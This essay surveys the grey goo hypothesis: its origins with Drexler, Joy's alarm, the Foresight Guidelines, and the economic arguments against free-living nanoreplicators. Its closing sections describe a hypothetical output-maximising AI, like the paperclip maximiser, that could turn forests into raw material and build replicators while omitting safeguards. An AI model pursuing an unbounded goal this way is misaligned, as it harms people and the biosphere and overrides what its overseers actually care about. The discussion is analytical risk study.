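# Grey goo: could a misspecified production goal drive self-replicating nanotechnology out of control?

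## The grey goo hypothesis and where it came from

Grey goo is a hypothetical global catastrophe in which tiny machines copy themselves out of control and turn living matter, and perhaps much else on the Earth's surface, into more machines. Nobody has built a machine that could do this. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler coined the term in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which introduced many readers to nanotechnology. Robert Freitas preferred the name "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the world's environment, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, the first quantitative analysis of the scenario.

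Three claims make up the hypothesis. It must be possible to build a machine that feeds and copies itself in the open environment. Someone, or something, must actually build one, by mistake or on purpose. And the copies must spread faster than anybody can stop them. The probability of the catastrophe is then a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(possible) × P(built, if possible) × P(not stopped, if built)

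If any one factor is very small, the product is small too. So a chemist who thinks the machines are impossible and an economist who thinks nobody would want them can both dismiss grey goo without agreeing on anything else.

### What a machine needs in order to copy itself

Much of the disagreement is about what a machine needs from outside to make a copy of itself. A blacksmith can use a hammer, tongs and an anvil to make another set of the same tools. The tools can't do this on their own, because the smith supplies the knowledge and muscle, and other people supply the iron and coal. Tools like these form an autoproductive system, which people can use to make a duplicate, but only with outside instructions and supplies.

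A self-replicator carries its own instructions and copies itself without outside direction, but it may work only in a special setting. For example, a machine might be able to copy itself only in a tank of purified chemicals. These chemicals are its feedstock, the raw material that a manufacturing system is designed to take in, and the copying stops when they run out. A free-living replicator finds its own materials and energy in the natural environment, as bacteria and dandelions do. Grey goo requires free-living replicators, so a machine that depends on its tank could not cause it, however fast it multiplied.

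Two proposed designs for molecular manufacturing recur in the literature. Molecular manufacturing means building products by using nanoscale machinery to place molecules or atoms in chosen positions (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of a few atoms). The assembler, which Drexler proposed in 1986, is a self-contained nanoscale machine that builds things molecule by molecule. The nanofactory, which he later preferred, is a desktop-sized factory whose molecular tools stay in fixed positions and work on purified chemicals supplied from outside.

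### Self-copying machines before 1986

The idea of a machine that copies itself is older than nanotechnology. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out that such a machine would need a constructor that builds whatever its instructions describe, and a device that duplicates the instructions. The machine first follows the instructions to build its offspring, then copies them and passes the copy on. Von Neumann's imagined machine had a plentiful stock of ready-made parts, so it did not need to gather raw materials from its surroundings.

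In their survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) name the physicist Freeman Dyson as perhaps one of the earliest scientists to see a public danger in self-replicating machines. In a 1972 lecture, Dyson imagined engineers of the next century building and programming a single "egg machine". The egg and its progeny would multiply, specialise and coordinate like the cells of a bird, until they had grown into an industrial complex that could build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. Dyson thought that wise use would end poverty and that unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". He assumed that the programs would stay under human control, so the disaster he had in mind would come from what people told the machines to do, whereas in later accounts the machines escape.

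Philip K. Dick had already described a badly instructed economy of this sort in his story "Autofac" (1955), which Freitas and Merkle quote at length. In the story, a network of automatic factories keeps running after a five-year war because the people who once controlled it can no longer tell it that the war is over. Each factory keeps to its own territory, but nothing limits the network as a whole. It has used up half a dozen basic minerals, and its search teams are looking for the last scraps. The factories work perfectly well, but their order to produce includes no condition for stopping.

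### Drexler's assembler and the arithmetic of doubling

Drexler described a version of the self-copying factory smaller than a cell and estimated how fast it could work. In his description, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, an assembler looks like a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape, a polymer molecule whose bumps encode instructions as the holes in a punched paper tape do. Conveyors bring molecules to the front, and the arm places them where they bond to the unfinished product.

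He took his estimate of speed partly from biology and partly from scale. A fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules a second. An arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can move back and forth about fifty million times as rapidly, so a million movements a second would, by its own standards, be sluggish. Then he counted atoms. Each arm needs about a million, a simple computer about 100 million, and the complete replicator fewer than 150 million. To leave a margin for error he assumed a billion. These figures fix the generation time, the time a replicator needs to make one copy of itself:

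1,000,000,000 atoms ÷ 1,000,000 atoms per second = 1,000 seconds

That is a little under 17 minutes, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

Drexler asked his readers to imagine one such machine floating in a bottle of chemicals. Ten hours contain 36,000 seconds, so the original alone could make 36 copies in that time. But each copy also makes copies. The population doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after *n* generations it stands at 2ⁿ. Ten hours allow 36 generations, which gives

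2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

or about 68.7 billion machines. Even then there would be almost nothing to see. If each machine weighs as much as a billion carbon atoms, roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, the whole population weighs less than one and a half milligrams. A little over eight hours later it would weigh a tonne. Drexler carried the sum further: in less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, and in another four hours the Sun and all the planets together.

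Drexler meant the last steps of his calculation to be absurd, and he ended it by saying they would follow only "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before". The self-replicator in the bottle depends on a feedstock that somebody has to provide. The passage comes from a chapter on abundance, and it illustrates both how fast doubling is and why it has to end, since copying cannot create matter at any speed.

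The arithmetic does show that any warning would come late. A population that doubles every 1,000 seconds until its supply runs out will have consumed only half of it 1,000 seconds before the end, and about a twelfth of it an hour before. Whether anything like this could happen outdoors depends on whether the living world could supply the raw materials, a possibility Drexler took up seven chapters later.

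### The warning in *Engines of Creation*

Drexler gave grey goo only two paragraphs and a note, in chapter 11. He argued that the machines would need only to outcompete living things, which is a weaker requirement than most retellings assume. He wrote that engineered "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of 1986 could outcompete real plants and crowd the biosphere with inedible foliage. Tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could outcompete real bacteria, blow about like pollen, and reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days.

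The replicator does not have to be intelligent, hostile or especially well made in either case. It has to outcompete the organisms that now live on the same light and nutrients, and those organisms never evolved against rivals built from other materials. The artificial plants could kill real plants by taking their light, without consuming living tissue, and the animals that eat real plants would then starve. Drexler supported his claim that people could not stop such replicators by pointing out that we already have trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies, which nobody designed to be hard to control. He added that this held if people made no preparation, so the passage is a case for preparing.

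The argument is weakest where it moves from a superior part to a superior organism. A solar cell collects light better than a leaf, but the leaf belongs to a plant that builds itself from air, water and soil, repairs its own damage and scatters seed. In his two paragraphs, Drexler assumes that an artificial plant could do all of this with the materials around it, which it would have to do before its better leaves gave it any advantage.

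Drexler remarked that masses of uncontrolled replicators need not be grey or gooey, but he liked the phrase "grey goo" because it was a reminder that machines could wipe out every living thing and still be duller than one kind of lawn weed. Such machines would be superior in evolutionary terms because they leave more copies of themselves, yet they could be worth nothing to anyone. Competition selects for multiplying, and the things people value survive it only by luck or because something protects them.

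### From *Omni* to Bill Joy

The magazine *Omni* brought the idea to a mass readership in November 1986, within months of the book. The larger alarm came fourteen years later, with an essay in *Wired* by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) treated genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics as a single problem because the products of all three could copy themselves. Joy wrote that one bot can become many, whereas a bomb blows up only once. He also thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, unlike nuclear weapons, which had required rare materials and closely guarded information. This put mass destruction within the reach of small groups and even individuals, in his view.

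Joy had admired Drexler's book in the 1980s, but physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules act as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy went back to the book, was dismayed at how little he had remembered of its warnings, and concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. It had not happened by 2020. His inference was weak even at the time, because making a circuit out of molecules does not show that a machine of similar size could build another machine, let alone a copy of itself.

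Joy's essay quotes the warning about "plants" and "bacteria" in full and stresses that a simple laboratory accident could end life on Earth. Drexler had proposed an active shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere made of nanomachines that would attack dangerous replicators. Joy thought the shield would be as dangerous as the replicators, because nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic course, and argued that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

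Joy had a precedent for such restraint. The United States had unilaterally stopped developing biological weapons, and international conventions had prohibited biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Joy admitted that nanotechnology would be harder to restrain, because its commercial and military uses are hard to separate, companies were doing most of the work, and inspectors could verify a ban only by looking into trade secrets and private lives. He hoped that scientists would adopt a strong code of conduct, like the Hippocratic oath, and blow the whistle when necessary.

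Joy's essay made grey goo famous. In *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, Philip Ball wrote that grey goo had been widely discussed since the essay appeared, and that some lobbying groups had begun to call for a moratorium on nanotechnology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had set off Joy's unease, replied in October 2000. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable and that the sensible response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

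### The Foresight Guidelines

Such guidelines were already well advanced when Joy's essay came out. Drexler had founded the Foresight Institute in the 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology, and its members discussed regulation throughout the 1990s. With the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, they held a workshop, circulated drafts, and finalized the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology in 1999 and 2000. Freitas and Merkle, who helped write the guidelines, compare them to the rules on recombinant DNA that the US National Institutes of Health issued in the 1970s, an early case of biologists regulating themselves.

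Joy wanted researchers to give up a field of knowledge. The Guidelines leave the field open and rule out one kind of product: artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". In other words, nobody is to make a free-living replicator. The design rules add further barriers in case a machine gets out anyway:

- A replicator should depend on a single artificial fuel, or on artificial "vitamins" that exist nowhere in nature, so that an escaped machine starves.
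- It should need a broadcast signal in order to replicate, so that its operators can stop it by switching off the transmitter.
- It should have a termination date in its program.
- If it carries a full description of its own manufacture, that description should be in encrypted form, so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint.

The encryption rule is meant to block evolution. In living things, a small copying error usually leaves a working organism, and occasionally a better one. If every error ruins the blueprint, no altered line of machines can survive to improve. A machine that follows the rules on fuel and broadcast instructions lacks most of what makes a self-replicator dangerous. It is more like the blacksmith's tools, which depend on someone else for supplies and direction.

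Enforcement was to come from legal liability, criminal law for misuse, cheaper insurance for firms that complied and, "if possible", a competitive disadvantage for those that refused. In June 2000 Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed both Freitas and Merkle, became the first corporate supporter. Dyson thought the rules were perhaps "a bit too cautious", but noted that people could relax them later, as biologists had done with theirs. The rules also briefly influenced American legislation. In 2003 the House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safety standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines and for their release into the environment. Freitas and Merkle recount with some disappointment that the final act called only for a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules form ordered structures without any machine to place them.

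These safeguards protect better against the laboratory accident that Joy feared than against malice, because a builder who wants a free-living replicator will leave them out. Freitas and Merkle therefore wanted national and international law to prohibit replicators that were not inherently safe, but they expected that people would still need defences against lawbreakers and rogue states.

### The public dispute of 2003 and 2004

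The scenario entered national politics in Britain. Newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared swarms of nanomachines would reduce everything in their path to grey goo. Roger Highfield, in the *Spectator*, blamed Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, which one of the Prince's advisers, Sir Jonathon Porritt, had read on holiday. By Highfield's account, Porritt himself was concerned instead about the creation of materials that had never existed in nature. According to Ball, the government's science minister also confessed that his worries about nanotechnology centred on grey goo, though Ball himself was not worried about it.

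In June 2003, the British government commissioned an independent study from the Royal Society, the national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The two academies held a workshop for experts that autumn. According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants thought that self-replicating "nanorobots" were likely to be physically impossible. Some of them worried much more about nanotubes and other nanoparticles, which laboratories already made and which might harm health in unpredictable ways.

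The final report, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), came out on 29 July 2004 and had the same priorities. The academies asked for immediate research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles, and considered self-replicating machines too far in the future to concern regulators. The Register (2004) attributed the report's cautious tone to the recent dispute over genetically modified food, in which science had faced heavy public criticism.

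A machine that is "physically impossible" never needs a policy, but one that is "too far off for regulators" will need one later. Neither description covers whether anybody would want to build such a machine, a question Drexler had addressed a few weeks earlier.

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper arguing that nanofactories would do molecular manufacturing more simply and efficiently than self-replicators, so nobody would have an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. The Institute of Physics announced it under the headline *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). The headline overstated their claim, since Drexler said in the same announcement that the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators in theory. One Australian newspaper added to the confusion by reporting Drexler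 as saying that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology, and two sentences later that powerful non-replicating weapons were a far more serious danger.

A week after the announcement, Drexler (2004) described his regrets in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. In 1986 he had feared that people would be so taken with the benefits of nanotechnology, such as cures for cancer, that they would ignore its dangers, so he had sketched a worst case to make them consider both. He still believed that silence would have been irresponsible. But he had not expected swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate the public's idea of the field, or researchers to respond to the alarm by denying, wrongly in his view, that the original concepts were sound. Given the chance again, he would have chosen a less catchy name, and he suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less notice.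 He would also have started sooner with the desktop factory, a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet that, like a printer, could not move around on its own.

Drexler now called the scenario an "obsolete distraction". He wrote that studies of molecular manufacturing had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier, and that the main danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technologies under economic and strategic competition. His substitute name for grey goo, which begins with "deliberately", already reflects this emphasis on human choice.

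### From accident to purpose

If people ordinarily have no reason to build a free-living replicator, the remaining worry is an agent that does. Its reason could be malice or a misspecified goal. A misspecified goal is a stated objective that leaves out something its author cares about, so that pursuing it fully does harm. The order to the factories in "Autofac" is an example, because the people behind it also wanted some minerals to be left and never said so. A milder case in ordinary business is the externality, a harm from production that falls on people other than the buyer and the seller, such as smoke drifting over a factory's neighbours. The extreme case is an output maximiser, an agent that ranks outcomes only by how many units of a product exist. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary artificial intelligence that turns everything within reach into paperclips.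 Such an agent would treat a forest as raw material, and a machine that could live on the forest and multiply there might serve its goal. Grey goo could then result without any malfunction or escape. Termination dates and a dependence on artificial vitamins would not prevent it, because the builder would have a motive to omit them. The likelihood of a laboratory accident then matters less than whether any agent able to build free-living replicators could have a goal that they would serve.

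## Why manufacturers would have no use for free-living replicators

A company that made goods by molecular manufacturing would probably want machines that multiply. Chris Phoenix gave the reason in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*. If each copy took a day to build, one factory supplied with feedstock would grow to about a billion within a month (thirty doublings, or 2³⁰). But each of those factories could stand in a building, run on purchased chemicals and stop when its owner cut off the supply. Grey goo would require machines that collect their own feedstock outdoors, and the economic argument against it is that this ability would cost a manufacturer a great deal and earn it nothing.

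### What independence would cost

Phoenix and Drexler made this argument in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (June 2004). In exponential manufacturing, equipment can make more equipment, so capacity grows by doubling. In the paper's abstract, which appears in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), they acknowledge that this possibility first suggested runaway replication. But they write that a productive system of nanomachinery does not have to move about, use natural resources or undergo gradual mutation, and that no single machine in it has to be able to copy itself.

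Mixed biological matter is a poor input for a machine that places molecules one at a time. A leaf contains water, cellulose, proteins, fats and salts, and a machine that used leaves would have to break these down, sort the fragments and discard what it could not use before building anything. A factory can buy a simple compound such as acetylene, whose molecules are identical and contain only two carbon and two hydrogen atoms. Freitas and Merkle argue that such a feedstock also makes the machines safer. Assemblers and living things would both consist largely of carbon, but an assembler designed to use acetylene or butane would not compete with organisms for carbon.

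A free-living machine also has to carry a full set of instructions, a computer to read them, some means of moving around, and a casing to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (2003) stresses that a machine lacking any of these functions could not act as grey goo. (Phoenix co-founded the Center, so this is not an independent opinion.) None of this extra equipment makes any product. A manufacturer would have to pay for it in every machine, and would also lose the working time each machine spent building the same equipment for its offspring.

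Fixed machinery is also easier to supply with power, materials and information. A conveyor can deliver each molecule in a known position and orientation, whereas a machine adrift in a liquid has to wait for the molecule or search for it. Drexler's 1992 factory design, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, uses this advantage. A mechanism sorts and orients small organic molecules as they enter, and they then pass through ten stages in which larger and larger machines join larger and larger components. After about an hour, the system delivers an object weighing about a kilogram and measuring about 20 centimetres. Free-floating assemblers would have to multiply and then gather before they could build anything of that size.

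Phoenix and Drexler saw no "technological or economic motive" for a free-living design. The Foresight Institute's announcement called tiny self-replicating machines "needlessly inefficient and complicated", and compared a tool taken out of a nanofactory to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

The same reasoning applies to products that have to work outside the factory. A medical device has to move around inside a body, but it doesn't need to reproduce there. Freitas and Merkle propose that a factory make such devices and that a doctor inject them and later remove them. Without copying equipment, each device could be smaller, simpler and better suited to its task.

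The argument is weaker on the price of materials. Air, soil and sunlight are free, so a machine that lived on them would save its owner the cost of feedstock and the trouble of delivering it. Farmers grow crops partly for this reason. The argument therefore assumes that purified feedstock is cheap wherever molecular manufacturing exists. That is a fair assumption for a compound as simple as acetylene, but it would be less safe in a remote place with no supply lines, or for an order so large that purified feedstock ran short.

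### Instructions and parts from outside

A manufacturer that does want small machines to copy themselves can still keep them dependent, for example by leaving out the instructions. Von Neumann's machine, Drexler's assembler of 1986 and every living cell carry a complete plan of themselves. Freitas and Merkle describe a broadcast architecture in which one central computer holds the plan and sends out commands that many simple constructors obey at once. The signal can be pressure pulses in the surrounding fluid. According to Freitas and Merkle, Ralph Merkle called such constructors "gutless wonders" because they can barely interpret an order such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left".

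Copying then proceeds by remote control. The computer guides the first arm, step by step, through building a second. When it sends the same sequence again, both arms follow it, making four. Once there are enough arms, the operator changes the sequence and they all start making a product instead. Freitas and Merkle call this procedure nonautonomous replication. A constructor that drifted out of range of the signal would stop. Living cells use a similar arrangement. The nucleus keeps the DNA and sends copies of short stretches to as many as ten million ribosomes, which store no plans of their own and build proteins from these copies.

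The other way is the vitamin architecture, in which the machine cannot make some component it needs for copying and has to get it from outside. Freitas and Merkle give the example of mitochondria, the bodies inside cells that release energy from food. Mitochondria have their own DNA and multiply by splitting in two, but they import most of their proteins from the surrounding cell. If any one of three particular proteins is missing from the outer membrane, the mitochondrion cannot divide and instead grows into a single giant one. An engineer could choose a vitamin that does not exist in nature, as the Foresight Guidelines recommend.

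In exponential assembly, a proposed system that Freitas and Merkle describe, a robotic arm on one surface builds an arm on a facing surface, and the number of arms keeps doubling until both surfaces are full. The arms depend on an outside computer for control, an outside power source, and prefabricated parts that they cannot make.

The broadcast architecture, in which constructors receive their instructions from outside, is cheaper for a manufacturer as well as safer. Each constructor can be smaller, and the operator can switch all of them to a new product by changing one program. Relying on a "vitamin", a part the replicator needs but can't make, can also save money if a specialised plant makes that part better. This is why Phoenix and Drexler could treat safety as a by-product of good engineering. Neither method stops someone from deliberately building an independent replicator, and a broadcast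 signal protects only as long as nobody else can imitate it.

The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two nanofactories that can make the same range of products. One makes tiny standard blocks from canisters of acetylene and then joins them together. The other uses cassettes of finished blocks and only joins them, which takes perhaps a tenth of the machinery. The simpler factory could fairly easily make a copy of itself out of blocks, while the acetylene factory would need about a hundred times as much mechanism to copy itself. Yet a hostile government would gain far more from capturing the acetylene factory, because it can turn a common chemical into nearly anything, including a factory of the simpler kind. The post concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" for judging the risk of accident or abuse. That goes too far for grey goo, where copying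 is essential, but the example shows that a machine's raw materials matter as much as its ability to copy itself.

### When to stop copying and start producing

A manufacturer whose machines can make either more machines or the product has to decide when to switch from copying to production. Switching too early leaves too few machines to finish the order quickly, while switching too late delays the order. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, J. Storrs Hall worked out the best time to switch.

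Let *s* be the size of one replicator and *S* the size of the order, both measured in assembly steps. A single replicator takes one generation time to perform *s* steps, because that is how long it needs to build a copy of itself. Suppose the owner allows *k* generations of copying. There are then 2ᵏ machines, which together perform s·2ᵏ steps in each generation time. If all of them turn to the order, they finish it in S/(s·2ᵏ) generation times. The total, measured in generation times, is

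T = k + S/(s·2ᵏ)

The first term rises by one with each extra generation of copying, and the second falls by half. To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to *k* and set the result to zero:

1 − (S/s)·(ln 2)/2ᵏ = 0

s·2ᵏ = S·ln 2 ≈ 0.69 S

The owner should stop copying when the replicators together amount to about 69% of the order's size. Real machines finish whole generations, so in practice the owner compares the whole numbers of generations just below and just above the exact answer.

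Take an order a million times the size of one replicator, so that S/s = 1,000,000. The exact minimum falls at k = 19.4. The totals for some whole numbers are:

| Generations of copying | Replicators | Generation times spent on the order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 976.56 | 986.56 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 15.26 | 31.26 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 3.81 | 21.81 |
| 19 | 524,288 | 1.91 | 20.91 |
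| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.95 | 20.95 |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 0.03 | 25.03 |

The job finishes soonest with nineteen generations of doubling. It then takes about 20.9 generation times, or a little under six hours at Drexler's 1,000 seconds per generation. A twentieth generation would take one generation time and save slightly less than one. Another doubling shortens the job only if the remaining work would take the existing machines more than two generation times.

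Hall's rule minimises time and does not account for the cost of the machines. After nineteen generations, the owner has half a million replicators that together are about half as big as the order, and may have no further use for them. Stopping after sixteen generations would make the job take 50% longer but require only an eighth as many machines. A manufacturer that pays for materials would therefore usually stop earlier than under the rule, unless another order was waiting.

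Larger orders postpone the stopping point only slightly. An order a thousand times bigger, a billion times the size of one replicator, takes 29 generations of copying and about 30.9 generation times in all. Each doubling of the order adds one generation. If the order has no limit, the remaining work always exceeds two generation times, so another round of copying always looks worthwhile. An owner who followed the formula would keep making machines and never start on the product. In practice something else would have to end the copying, such as a shortage of material. Ordinary customers order a definite number of things, so a manufacturer that serves them has a reason to stop copying.

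The rule applies equally to free-floating replicators and to nanofactories that build nanofactories, but the model behind it helps to show why a free-living design would be slow. The generation time is the size of the machine divided by the number of assembly steps it performs each second. Doubling the number of identical arms therefore doesn't shorten the generation time if it also doubles the size of the machine. A shell, a propulsion system, an onboard computer and a digestive system add size without adding any arms. If they doubled the size, which is a guess made only for illustration, the generation time would double too. The free-living machine would then produce 32,768 descendants in the time a stripped-down machine takes to produce a billion.

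Specialised machinery widens the gap. Hall compared two imaginary systems at opposite extremes. The simple one is a single robot arm that obeys broadcast instructions. It contains ten million atoms, places a hundred of them a second, and takes about 28 hours to copy itself. After 60 generations, or 69 days, its descendants could together place 10²⁰ atoms a second, or about two milligrams of carbon. The complex system is 200,000 times as big as the arm and contains about a hundred kinds of assembly line, each making one kind of part. Because its lines work so much faster, it copies itself in two milliseconds and reaches the same output after 17 generations, in 34 milliseconds. Hall chose the fastest figures he could justify, and warned that the supply of materials, energy and instructions would become a limit. His conclusion that the complex system grows faster is more reliable than the exact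 figures.

A manufacturer that began with the simple arm would avoid the 69-day wait by using a series of designs that Hall suggested, each about 5.8 times as complex as the one before and twice as fast to copy. Two generations turn one machine into four, which is 69% of 5.8, so under the stopping rule the manufacturer then switches to building the next design. The first step takes about 100 hours, the next 50 and the next 25, so the whole series takes no more than about 200 hours, however many designs it includes. The plan assumes that engineers have finished every design in advance, and Hall expected this design work to be the real bottleneck.

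In this scheme no design copies itself for more than a few generations, so a machine specialised in making exact copies of itself is a poor choice. Hall thought a free-floating design, like a bacterium in a nutrient solution, was probably not the best either. He preferred to attach all the machines to a common framework that brings them materials and instructions. In his mature design no machine copies itself; assembly lines build robots, and the robots build more assembly lines. Hall called such a system self-replicating because each type of machine in it is made by another, but it takes its raw materials and energy from outside.

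### Replicators against an expandable factory

One proposed use for independent replicators is defence. Over dinner in 2005, Kurzweil told Brad Templeton, a colleague of Drexler's at Foresight, that he suspected researchers had dropped such replicators for largely political reasons, and that he thought people would still need them to fight hostile ones. Templeton responded in *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*.

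Templeton imagined an outbreak of a new pathogen, biological or artificial, and a nanomachine designed to hunt it down. Defenders want a billion of these hunters quickly. A hunter that can copy itself has to build two sets of parts, one for hunting and one for copying. Templeton allowed half an hour for each set, so the population doubles every hour and a single hunter becomes a billion in 30 hours. A permanent factory containing a billion constructors builds only the hunting parts and delivers the first billion hunters in half an hour. Templeton compared the factory to bone marrow, which makes red blood cells that cannot reproduce.

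A factory of fixed size, making two billion hunters an hour, would eventually fall behind replicators that doubled every hour. By the end of hour 36 it would have made 72 billion hunters, against 68.7 billion replicators, but an hour later there would be 137 billion replicators and 74 billion hunters. Templeton answered that the factory could grow too. Its constructors can build more constructors in less than half an hour, because each one relies on the factory for control and supplies and is simpler than a complete replicator. To make a trillion hunters, the factory would need at most five hours to double ten times and another half hour to build them. A single replicator would need 40 hours to multiply to a trillion.

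About half of the factory's advantage comes from its head start. If it also had to begin with one constructor, it would need up to 15 hours to build a billion, and its first billion hunters would be ready after about 15.5 hours instead of half an hour. That is still faster than the replicators' 30 hours, but it depends on Templeton's assumption that the two sets of parts take equally long to build. He thought the hunting parts would probably take much less time. In that case a replicator would double almost as quickly as the factory, and most of the remaining advantage would disappear. Someone would also have to pay for a billion constructors to stand idle between emergencies, as cities pay for fire engines.

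Replicators have the advantage of multiplying where the enemy is, while a factory's hunters have to travel there. Templeton expected the delay to be small if defenders spread factories around the body and the environment. He added that a factory is big enough to use radio, so it could pass on an improved strategy at once, and that replicators might not be able to fight while copying themselves. A reader, Alex Goldman, commented that wasted space was a stronger objection to replicators than lost time, because a billion replicators contain a billion copies of the factory.

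Kurzweil's suspicion that the engineering argument had political motives does not fit the dates well. Drexler published his factory design in 1992, and Hall argued for attached machinery before Joy's 2000 essay made grey goo a public embarrassment. Political motives may have encouraged people to repeat the argument, but they did not produce it.

### Builders who are not looking for efficiency

A builder that wants cheap products and can buy what it needs would choose a factory, but the argument so far covers only such builders. Efficiency matters less to someone who wants a weapon, a threat or a reputation. A machine that is less efficient than a factory may also still be more efficient than a bacterium, and the comparison with bacteria would decide whether it could spread outdoors. Drexler's 1986 warning required only that replicators outcompete living things.

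Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, agreed that manufacturers could do without free-living replicators, but objected that this "does not imply that they cannot be built, or that nobody will build them". Phoenix and Drexler did not claim otherwise. They acknowledged in their abstract that people could use advanced nanotechnology to build such devices, "with great difficulty and little incentive", and wrote that governments can and should prohibit them. Such a ban would place almost no burden on honest producers if they really have no use for these machines.

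Armies are the most obvious builders whose aims differ from those of manufacturers. Phoenix and Drexler expected them to prefer weapons that do not replicate, because such weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment. Commanders also want weapons that they can aim and that stop working when the war ends, whereas a free-living replicator would eventually reach the country that released it. In the 2014 conversation, Phoenix was most worried that nanofactories would produce new weapons at an exponential rate. One country might then gain a decisive lead, and its rivals might attack before it could do so. This scenario involves no free-living replicators, since the factories stay in their buildings. Phoenix and Treder (2003) wrote in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* that a controlled nanofactory "would pose no inherent danger", but this can be true only if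 the controls also cover what the factory makes.

For sabotage and blackmail, unlike manufacturing, uncontrolled spread is part of the attraction. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted by Freitas, saw essentially no military or commercial value in grey goo and only limited value for terrorists, but thought it could serve as a tool for blackmail. Cleaning up even one outbreak would be expensive and might severely damage the area. A blackmailer needs only machines that are hard enough to remove that the victim would rather pay, even if they could not consume the biosphere.

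The same passage mentions irresponsible hobbyists. People have written and released large numbers of computer viruses, often just for the challenge, and most of those who release them could not have written them. If a skilled designer published a working replicator, less skilled people could make altered versions. Phoenix told GiveWell that grey goo would serve no practical purpose, but also that somebody would probably try to make it eventually. Both can be true, because someone may try even if almost everyone else has no reason to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 groups had the ability and that each had one chance in 100,000 of trying in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt would be almost 10% a year. Once the ability is widespread, the typical manufacturer's motives therefore cannot settle the matter.

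Anyone who tried to build a free-living replicator would still be a long way from success. Phoenix listed what the builder would need: a miniature mobile factory, a miniature mobile processor for feedstock, a small, efficient computer for each machine, a system for harvesting materials, and a machine too small to clean up easily. He expected other dangers from molecular manufacturing to arrive well before anyone could combine these.

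The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology stated that molecular manufacturing "poses no risk of producing gray goo by accident at any point". This is convincing for a nanofactory, because a fault would have to supply several complex functions that nobody had designed. It is less convincing for a firm that deliberately built a machine to multiply outdoors, for a purpose such as cleaning up pollution, and relied on a termination date to stop it. If that safeguard failed, the result would be an accident caused by negligence, even though the firm had chosen to build the dangerous part. The argument from efficiency makes this choice unlikely, and the Foresight Guidelines would forbid it.

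Freitas wanted the law to treat molecular manufacturing like other technologies that have both safe and dangerous forms. For example, anyone may fly a kite, but governments regulate civil aircraft, and treaties restrict ballistic missiles to a few countries. He and Merkle had already called for a ban on free-living replicators. That ban would be the strictest rule, with lighter regulation for machines that depend on vitamins and broadcast instructions.

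Later assessments also distinguished accident from intent. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a brief study for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, found little consensus about whether the technology was feasible. Its summary adds that self-replicating machines able to consume the Earth's resources "would have to be designed deliberately", and that it was highly uncertain whether anyone could make them.

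In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) informally surveyed people who studied catastrophic risks at a conference in Oxford, asking them to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. For weapons made by molecular nanotechnology, the median answers were 25% for at least a million deaths, 10% for at least a billion, and 5% for human extinction. For the single biggest nanotechnology accident, they were 5%, 1% and 0.5%. The median estimate for extinction was thus ten times as high for weapons as for an accident. Phoenix and Drexler had also ranked weapons as the greater danger four years earlier.

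The figures are now mainly of historical interest. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating them with caution, because they had left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero, and they expected several kinds of bias. The categories also do not match the argument about grey goo. An accident could be something other than runaway replication, and a weapon could be a replicator released on purpose. A builder that meant no harm but wanted as many copies of something as possible would fit neither category well. Respondents might have counted it under superintelligent AI, to which they also gave a 5% chance of causing extinction.

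## Why a machine told to maximise output might build them

Manufacturers don't need free-living replicators because their customers order a limited number of products and purified feedstock is easier to use than whatever grows outdoors. An artificial agent pursuing a production goal might have neither reason to avoid them. If the goal sets no limit on output, the agent will eventually use up any stock of purified feedstock, and forests and soil will be its next source of material.

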